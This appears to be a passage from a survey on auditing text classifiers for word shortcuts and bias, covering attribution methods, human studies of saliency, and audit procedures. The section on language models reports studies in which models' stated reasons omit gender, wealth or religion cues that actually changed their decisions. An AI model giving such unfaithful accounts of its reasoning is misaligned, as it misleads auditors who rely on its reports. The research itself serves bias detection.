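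Wang and colleagues use the effect of swapping identity words as the correct answer in all their detection results. An auditor with the same word list could skip the explanation and swap the words. For race or gender, this takes one extra run of the classifier per comment, while explanations on Qwen3-4B took 4.2 seconds per comment with occlusion and 0.24 seconds with gradients. Swapping is the better method for measuring how unfair a model is or choosing between models, because it is faster and its results mean the same thing for every model.

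Swapping identity words requires a sensible counterpart for each one. Dixon and colleagues note that some of these words have other uses, such as "black" and "white", which are also colours. Replacing "Jewish" with "Christian" in a comment about the Holocaust gives a false or baffling sentence, so the classifier's output for it is little help in understanding its output for the original. An attribution needs no counterpart, so an auditor can use it on comments that can't be sensibly rewritten.

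Occlusion can also reveal a bias that swapping cannot detect, where a classifier treats any mention of religion or race as a sign of toxicity. In the example of the Muslim neighbours, removing the religious words would expose this bias even if all three versions scored 0.60. But occluding a known word is itself a direct edit, much like UNMASK's removal of identity words from CivilComments, so this supports testing more than one edit rather than using explanations in general.

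Word lists are rarely complete. Wang and colleagues repeated the gender tests with attributions for only five pronouns, while still measuring unfairness by swapping the full list of 222 words per gender, and detection was almost as good. This result is useful when an auditor knows the type of bias and some of its vocabulary. But gendered pronouns are so common that the result may not carry over to religion, where no handful of words appears in most comments.

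Explanations are most useful when there is not yet a list of words to test. Dixon and colleagues wanted to stop choosing identity words by hand, and Kennedy and colleagues partly did so by taking theirs from the features of a linear classifier. An explanation scores every word in a comment, including names, places and slang that nobody thought to swap. NLPGuard, a later system for auditing whole classifiers, uses these scores to build its list of suspect words.

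## Can people find a bias they were not told about?

Researchers who plant a token or swap identity words know which word to watch, but an auditor with an unfamiliar classifier usually doesn't. Even when an explanation is faithful, the auditor has to notice the highlighted word, see that it has nothing to do with the task, and conclude that the classifier is at fault.

### Three experiments with LIME

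Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can find a bias they were not told about, and the results of all three experiments favoured LIME. The first experiment compared the original newsgroup classifier, which relied on header words, with the one trained on cleaned posts, which did better on web pages. The participants were online workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. A hundred people did this in each of four set-ups, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the posts. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and posts chosen to cover many important words.

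In the second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five new people. A third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With posts chosen for coverage, three rounds removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

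The third experiment used photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, ten of its predictions. Two were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow:

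| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These results show that people can recognise a bad feature when an explanation shows it to them, but are weaker evidence that people would look for one unprompted. In the first experiment, one of the two classifiers had to be worse, and the differences between their explanations showed where to look. In the second, the instruction to mark words for deletion implied that some of them were bad. In the third, nearly half of the students thought of snow without any explanation, and some of the others might have done so on a second look at the same pictures. A control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have settled this.

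*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger study with such controls, in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One of its datasets also used huskies and wolves to produce a biased model. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw a map of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. Seeing the irrelevant maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than seeing no explanation.

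### Signals planted in images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when nobody tells the user which signal to look for. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one category.

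To check that a model relied on the signal, they computed a spurious score. It covers images that lack the signal and that the model f does not assign to the linked category j:

spurious score = P( f(x with the signal added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every category. They then used an index of visual similarity to compare the maps that explanation methods produced for the two kinds of model. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

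Each measure scores how similar two maps are. The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure represents a user who does not know the signal and sees only images without it. It compares the spurious and normal models' maps of those images, and a high value means nothing would alert the user. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of images with the signal. A high value is bad here because the normal model ignores the signal, so the two maps should differ.

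The table gives the bone age results for two gradient-based methods. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were within 0.04 of the plain gradient throughout.

| Measure | Tag: gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
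| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but hardly highlighted the blur at all. Guided backpropagation looks best in the first row, but its maps were also the most alike for the two models, so it partly highlights whatever stands out in an image. False alarms were worst for dog breeds, where the gradient map of a normal model had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for the model that used the tag.

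Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal an unknown tag. The value of 0.37 doesn't establish this by itself, because it means the two models' maps of ordinary images looked rather different. But a user has only one model, and so only one of the maps. Since the tag is not in the image, nothing in that map would lead the user to think of hospital tags.

They also tested concept activation, the kind of explanation that Nejadgholi and colleagues applied to sentiment. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the user tested for them. Tests of ordinary medical concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong.

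### Two hundred people, with and without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. About a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter knew nothing about the field. The table shows the median ratings.

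| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the hint, no method led people to reject the spurious model. With it, only concept activation did, and only for visible signals.

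The ratings are a little more favourable to explanations than that summary. Without a hint, all three methods lowered the spurious model's median from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so people seem to have sensed some difference between the models. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who got that rating would not know what to fix.

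### Which parts should carry over to words

All of this evidence comes from images. A word is always visible in a text, so text has no exact counterpart to a blurred background, and the results for the tag are more relevant. The closest textual equivalents of the blur are properties that no single word carries, such as the Reuters house style in the fake-news corpus, the length of a text, or a missing header. Word scores will probably do as badly on these as the maps did on the blur.

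The problem of looking at the wrong examples should carry over fully to text classifiers. An explanation can highlight "posting" only in a text that contains it. The word appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training posts, so six random posts would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.78⁶) of including it at least once. For a word in 0.3% of texts, ten random texts would have only a 3% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 1,000 texts. False alarms should carry over too, since several things are known to cause them in explanations of text classifiers.

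A hospital tag looks out of place on an X-ray, but a surname or the word "never" is a normal part of a sentence. The names "sternlight" and "netcom", for example, passed as sensible evidence about cryptography. I therefore expect unknown word shortcuts to be easier to display than unknown image signals, but not always easier to recognise.

### Can a machine read what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than these results suggest. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which takes one explanation and predicts whether the model being explained is spurious. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models, used explanations from 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on explanations from the other 30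 of each. The score is the second classifier's test accuracy, and 0.5 is chance level.

On two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, every explanation method scored above 0.5. Integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. On the second dataset, the guesses were almost perfect even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated category. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps for those images that would help a person.

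They also found a weakness in the earlier measures. In a toy test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for ideal maps, so a high score may mean little without a random baseline. The noise maps scored 0.51 on the researchers' own measure.

The reply shows that the information exists, but not that an auditor could extract it. The second classifier had learned from 140 models with known answers, half of them trained on the same signal it then had to detect. An auditor has only one model. A harder test would be to train the second classifier on some signals and test it on others. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the information is often invisible to people, and so agree with Adebayo and colleagues on the point that matters most for an audit.

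### How readers misjudge highlighted words

People can misread even simple highlights on text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews. The shade of red on each word supposedly showed its importance to a sentiment classifier, but was random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

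The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also gave lower ratings to short words and to words in long sentences, and higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meaning. Ratings also rose gradually during the session. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. An auditor who reacted this way would miss a shortcut, since the highlight is meant to show that the model used something it had no reason to use.

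A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. A third, with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients, again found an effect of word length but not of sentiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and order with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts. Readers thus tend to underrate short, neutral words like "no" or "Re" even before considering what they mean. In Schuff and colleagues' third study, replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions.

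### When the highlighted words suggest a familiar bias

People react to highlights that suggest a bias they already know about. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same 14 recommendations from a classifier, eight of which were right. Most of the recommendations, and all of the wrong ones, followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers.

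One group saw no explanation. The other two saw LIME highlights from two models that made the same predictions on these 14 texts. One model used only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
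| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | – | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Nobody had told the participants about a gender bias, but those who saw gendered words rated the model one point less fair. They also rejected more of its recommendations, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of the study. They rejected correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1%.

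Without highlights, people mistook women professors for teachers more often than they did men professors, by 19.3 percentage points. Gendered highlights reduced this gap to 9.7 points by changing who was misclassified, without making decisions better. Job-related highlights widened the gap, although the recommendations were identical. A reassuring explanation can therefore make people less likely to correct a biased output.

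More explanation can also make bias harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people used a discriminatory model that did not classify texts. Those who received the most information followed 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. The two groups that received the most explanatory information were the least likely to identify the model as unfair.

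Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared word highlights with explanations written by a language model for a detector of fake reviews. They based the written explanations on interviews with ten people about how they judge reviews. In a study with 166 participants, the written explanations did better on measures such as understandability, satisfaction and trust. They did not test whether anyone could find a fault in the detector. They object that highlighted words often reflect statistical correlations rather than cues that people find meaningful. But an auditor needs to see those correlations, and an explanation fitted to the reader's own reasoning could easily leave them out.

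### What a prior suspicion contributes

An auditor who already suspects a bias knows which texts to open and which category to explain. To confirm a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain it and computing the attributions for the category it is linked to. The auditor can also recognize a full stop highlighted in red as a sign of the suspected bias, when it might otherwise be puzzling, and can test a suspected word directly by editing it.

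The participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study already suspected gender bias, since most people know that gender can bias decisions about jobs. Few people expect the word "posting" or a reviewer's surname to bias a classifier. Explanations without a hint are therefore likely to work better for familiar social biases than for generic words, although no study here compares the two directly.

In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the hint also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 among people who saw no explanation. An auditor who expects a fault may find one in a sound classifier, so a fair test has to count false positives.

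### A blind test for auditors of text classifiers

Such a test would start with several copies of one classifier. In some, the researchers would tie an ordinary word to a category: a surname in one copy, a header word in another and a function word in a third. In one more copy, they would tie a writing style to a category instead of a single word. They would plant nothing in the rest.

The spurious score is easy to adapt to text. Researchers insert a suspect word into texts outside a category and compare the share that switch to that category with the share that switch when control words are inserted. Ravuru and Srivastava's quick screen requires no edits because it looks for wrong predictions on texts that already contain the word.

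The threshold of 0.85 would be too high to apply to every copy, because it selects models in which the signal nearly always overrides everything else. Negation words, for example, shift BERT's output far less. The test should also include weak shortcuts at realistic frequencies, and auditors should draw their own texts so that they can miss a rare word, as they could in practice.

The researchers would randomly give each auditor one of four aids: the texts and predictions alone, a list of words with high odds ratios, real explanations, or explanations from an unrelated model. Within each group, some auditors would get no hint, some would hear that the classifier might use irrelevant words, and some would get a short list of suspect words that includes the planted one. All would name the words they believe the classifier misuses and say whether they would deploy it.

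Scoring requires auditors' answers for both the biased and the unmodified copies. If 60% of auditors name the planted word in the biased copy and 15% name it in the unmodified one, the detection rate is 45 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Auditors might also name a real shortcut that nobody planted, so the researchers would have to test every named word by editing the text before counting it as a mistake.

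A study needs about 100 auditors per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%. Letting each person examine several classifiers would reduce that number, but anyone who has found one planted word will look for the next, so only the first classifier each auditor examines gives a fully blind result.

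## Can a language model report which words swayed its own classification?

Many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model with descriptions of the categories instead of training a classifier. An auditor can ask the same model for its reasons, which usually come as a list of the words that mattered, a short justification written after the label, or reasoning written before it.

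Only reasoning that comes before the label can affect it, because the model produces each token from the ones before. A justification written afterwards may correctly describe how the model chose the label, but nothing ensures this. The model writes the justification like any other text, by choosing likely next words, and its training rewards reasons that sound right to people. If it explains a positive label by pointing to "superb", it may have relied on that word, or it may only have learned that people give such reasons.

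In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 many times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. In one explanation for the first version, it cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and in one for the second, it cited the older candidate's experience.

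The example follows a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted cues in prompts, such as text suggesting a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can also lower its accuracy, and that outputs vary between runs. An auditor who adds "explain your answer" to the prompt may be testing a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

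### Word lists and edits that the model proposes

A model's report is easiest to check when it is a list of words. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words without which nobody could determine a review's sentiment. They then blacked out those words and gave the review back to the model in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list passed if the model could no longer classify the review. They also asked models to do the blacking out, or to edit the text so that its label would change.

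On film reviews, the edits were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral and the blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two other tasks but not on reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general. These models are now old, but because faithfulness depends on the model and the task, a good result for one classifier doesn't carry over to another.

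*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the editing test with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on film reviews and natural language inference. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that changed the model's own label rose by 12 percentage points. When the models had to name the key evidence before editing, their edits matched human annotations better but changed the label less often, which made them a less accurate description of the model.

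Even a successful edit is weak evidence about vocabulary bias. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" should reverse the label of any competent sentiment classifier, including one that also favours certain actors' names. The edit shows that the model responds to opinion words, but not whether it also responds to names.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares four open models' own lists of important words with gradient-based attributions. The models listed words that mattered for the decision, whereas the attribution methods tended to favour structural and formatting tokens. This does not clearly favour self-reports. Some formatting tokens may have scored highly because the models did rely on them, as classifiers can with shortcuts such as email headers.

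Madsen and colleagues' study, and this study on two of its three tasks, examined explanations only for texts that the model had classified correctly. Those tests therefore excluded the errors that shortcuts cause.

### Does the justification mention a word that changed the label?

A more direct test inserts a word into the text. If the label changes, a faithful explanation should mention the word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced this test and found unfaithful explanations in up to 59% of cases for small models trained on human-written explanations.

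Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) extended it to 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. In one example, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen2.5-72B gave the neutral label a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that the man could be sweeping inside. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The new explanation did not mention "greyish". Each explanation is convincing by itself, and only comparing them shows that the same fact supported two different labels. The new label is also the correct one, so a check for errors would have missed the problem.

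A model could pass this test by repeating the whole text in every explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than harmless ones. This matters because influential insertions are rare. On a task where the model picks the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose its explanations mentioned 70% of the words that changed the answer and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 insertions, they would mention about 10 influential words and 99 harmless ones, so only about one in eleven of the mentioned words would have changed the answer.

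Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations. They warn that the tasks were common-sense ones, on which an accurate model probably uses the same reasons as a person. A model that had only learned to imitate human explanations would therefore also score well. A classifier's reasons are least likely to match a person's when it relies on a shortcut, because no person would offer the shortcut as a reason.

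### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentions

Matton and colleagues examined whole concepts, such as a person's gender or wealth, instead of single words. For each concept in a question, they computed two numbers:

effect = average divergence between the model's answers before and after an edit to the concept

mention rate = share of explanations that present the concept as a reason

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts.

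One question describes a rich man double-checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks which man is generally incompetent. The model can choose either man or answer "undetermined". The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03. The faithfulness score was −0.34.

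Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order means little. The edits were more informative than the scores. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" to the question above and cited its ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made GPT-4o cautious, but it left this out of its explanations.

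### Evidence from newer models

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, each with a yes-or-no decision. Other language models then predicted how the first model would decide a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

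gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The measured gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations that other models wrote for the same decisions helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's explanation of its own decision seems to contain some information that other models' explanations lack.

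However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Bigger models gave better explanations in one open family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary ones. An auditor therefore can't assume a newer model reports its reasons more accurately.

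Most of their cases differ in facts that bear on the decision, such as a patient's cholesterol. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, instead looked for features that change a model's decision but that the model does not cite in the reasoning it writes beforehand. A language model read a few inputs, proposed features that might matter, and, for each feature, wrote two versions of each text, one with more of it and one with less. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

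Two Gemma 3 models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loan applications when the tone was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 points more when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in such a sentence, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

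To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases, secretly in half the cases and openly in the rest. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It can find only features that the proposing model suggests, and these may not include a stray header word.

These two studies are compatible, because a model's explanation can be informative about the main facts of a case and still omit a feature that changes a few decisions in a hundred. Words that the model mentions are worth testing, but words it omits may also have influenced the classification.

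Reasoning written before the answer may be more informative than a justification written after it. In a question-answering experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that reasoning written before the answer improved predictions of a model's other answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written afterward improved them by 3 to 4. But about three quarters of the gain from Llama 3's reasoning remained when it was used to predict other models' answers, so most of what the reasoning conveyed was about the passage and the question rather than about Llama 3.

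### Checking a stated reason against an edit

Suppose a company prompts a language model to sort emails into complaints and other messages, and an auditor suspects that the word "kindly" matters. The auditor takes 400 emails that contain a request and makes two versions of each, one with "kindly" and one with "please". The correct category is the same for both. These are invented results:

| | Complaint with "please" | Other with "please" |
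|---|---|---|
| **Complaint with "kindly"** | 180 | 6 |
| **Other with "kindly"** | 26 | 188 |

The label changed in 32 pairs, 26 in one direction and 6 in the other. If the word made no difference and the model's answers merely varied between runs, changes in each direction would be about equally common. A split at least this uneven would then occur about once in 2,000 tries, according to McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use. "Kindly" therefore makes the model less likely to recognise a complaint, by (26 − 6) / 400 = 5 percentage points. Because six pairs changed in the other direction, some of the 26 changes are probably due to chance too, so a single changed label is weak evidence that the word had an effect.

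The auditor then reads the model's stated reasons. Suppose they mention "kindly" or the polite tone in 3 of the 32 changed pairs (9%) and in 33 of the 368 unchanged ones (9%). Because the two rates are the same, the explanations provide no information about this word's effect. Someone who read only the explanations would see sensible remarks about refunds and late deliveries.

### Word scores when the model reasons first

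Written reasoning also complicates attribution. Suppose the model writes "The header suggests an atheism newsgroup" before it labels a post. The label then depends mostly on that sentence. If an auditor deletes "posting" from the post but keeps the sentence, the label will hardly change, so "posting" will get a low score even though it prompted the sentence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence back through the reasoning. They apply an ordinary attribution method to every part of the model's output, scoring how much each earlier part contributed to it. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores for each part add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two input words and one sentence of reasoning:

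| Source of influence | On the reasoning | On the label |
|---|---|---|
| "posting" | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "church" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning | – | 0.90 |

Scored directly, both words contribute 0.05 to the label. To include the indirect route, the method multiplies the scores along it and adds the result. "Posting" then gets 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77, and "church" gets 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23. For longer reasoning, a matrix A holds all the scores, and the formula

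Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

adds up every route at once, where I is the identity matrix.

Deleting the sentences that this method ranked highest lowered the probability of the original output faster than deleting those that direct scores ranked highest. This held in every comparison on maths problems and retrieval tasks, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method has two drawbacks for an audit. It sets negative scores to zero, which hides words that count against a category. It also rescales the scores, which gives a part that barely depends on anything the same total as one that depends strongly on a single word.

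Other methods make different compromises. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace as following influence back through the generated tokens for a limited number of steps. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how the score of one fixed response changes when a neutral token replaces the input words, then divides that change among the words, keeping the sign of each word's score.

When the output is a label, an auditor can avoid tracing by editing the text and having the model reason again. This measures the word's total effect, but it takes repeated runs because the reasoning varies. Suppose the model chooses atheism in 90 of 100 runs with "posting" in the text and in 60 of 100 without it. If it still chooses atheism in 89 of 100 runs when the auditor deletes the word but keeps the original reasoning, nearly all of the effect passes through the reasoning. If that reasoning never refers to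 the header, the word must have changed which other reasons the model wrote, as the applicant's religion did in the loan decision.

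## How is a whole classifier audited, repaired and checked again?

An attribution or an edit concerns one text or one suspected word. To audit a whole classifier, a team has to turn thousands of these results into a short list of words, find out which ones the classifier relies on, repair the fault and check that the repair worked. Another team can repeat the audit only if the first team records even the choices that may seem minor.

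Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, set a good example. They explained classifiers that predict dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They also published a table of settings, which includes the output they explained, the minimum word count and the share of words they deleted in each test. A team can keep a similar record for every step of an audit:

| Step | What to record |
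|---|---|
| 1. State the suspected failure | The claim, the categories involved and the smallest effect that would matter, all before any results |
| 2. Choose texts | Source, sampling rule, random seed and a list of the chosen texts |
| 3. Explain them | Versions of the classifier and software, method, settings, and whether the scores explain a probability or a raw score |
| 4. Pool the scores by word | Formula, minimum count, and the rule for joining word pieces and capitalised forms |
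| 5. Shortlist words | Cut-off, number of words considered, who judged them and what question they answered |
| 6. Look them up in the training data | Counts by category and by source |
| 7. Confirm by intervention | Edits, control words, number of texts and average change, including for words that failed |
| 8. Repair | Exact changes to the data or training, and every variant tried |
| 9. Check on fresh data | Source and date of the data, accuracy for each category and group, the same edits again, and a new shortlist |

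The claim in the first step must be specific enough for a test to show it false, such as "Header words raise the probability of atheism by at least five percentage points." "The classifier may be biased" is too vague for that. Setting the five-point threshold in advance also keeps the team from moving it until a favourite word passes.

### Choosing texts

A random sample shows how often a word matters, but it contains few of the texts in which shortcuts do harm. If 5% of predictions are wrong, 200 random texts will include about ten errors. Errors need their own sample because a shortcut tends to cause an error when its word appears in a text from the wrong category. Rare categories also need their own sample, since a category that makes up 1% of the texts would contribute only about two of the 200. Confident predictions can show which words are enough to determine a decision, but a probability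 near 1 hardly changes when a word is removed, so the team should explain the raw score for these texts. It should also pool the explanations from each sample separately, because a mixture that is half errors does not represent the classifier's usual predictions.

Reading hundreds of explanations takes a long time. Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME to choose a small set of texts that shows as many important words as possible. It starts from a matrix W with a row for each text and a column for each word, where W_ij is the size of word j's LIME weight in text i, without its sign. The importance of a word is

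I_j = √( Σ W_ij ), summed over all texts i

The coverage of a set V of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in their explanations:

c(V) = Σ I_j, summed over the words j with W_ij > 0 for at least one text i in V

The user sets a budget B, and the goal is the set of at most B texts with the highest coverage. Here is an invented example:

| | posting | host | church | god | keith |
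|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Importance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

SP-LIME adds texts one at a time, choosing the text that raises coverage the most. It picks post 1 first, which gives a coverage of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Post 2 would then add nothing, because the user has already seen "posting". Post 3 would add 1.2 and post 4 would add 1.0, so with a budget of two the user sees posts 1 and 3. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

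SP-LIME misses the surname "keith" in this example because the word has a small weight in a single post. The method favours words that matter in many texts, so a team looking for rare shortcuts needs to inspect more texts or run a separate search. SP-LIME saves reading time but not computation, because it has to explain every candidate text before choosing which ones to show.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulated user to test how well SP-LIME selects reviews. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one category and 20% in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests with nearly the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5% apart. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word it saw in the explanations and chose the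 forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. It found the better forest more often when SP-LIME picked the reviews than when they were picked at random, especially if it saw only a few. Real users will do worse, because they won't recognise every bad word.

### Pooling the scores

The next step is to turn the scores of single occurrences into one number per word. For a word with N occurrences and scores a_1 to a_N, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compute two averages:

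mean signed attribution = (1/N) Σ a_i

mean absolute attribution = (1/N) Σ |a_i|

The signed mean shows which category the word favours on balance, and the absolute mean shows how strong its scores are in either direction. SP-LIME's importance is based on a total instead. The three can give very different rankings, as in this invented set of 1,000 explained posts, where each word occurs at most once per post:

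| Word | Posts with the word | Score in each post | Total of absolute scores | Mean signed | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| posting | 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| keith | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| not | 300 | 0.20 in half, −0.20 in half | 60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| quokka | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ranking words by total score puts "the" above "keith", because 900 tiny scores add up to more than 20 large ones. Either mean puts "quokka" first because of a single post. The signed mean also ranks "not" low, because its large positive and negative scores cancel out.

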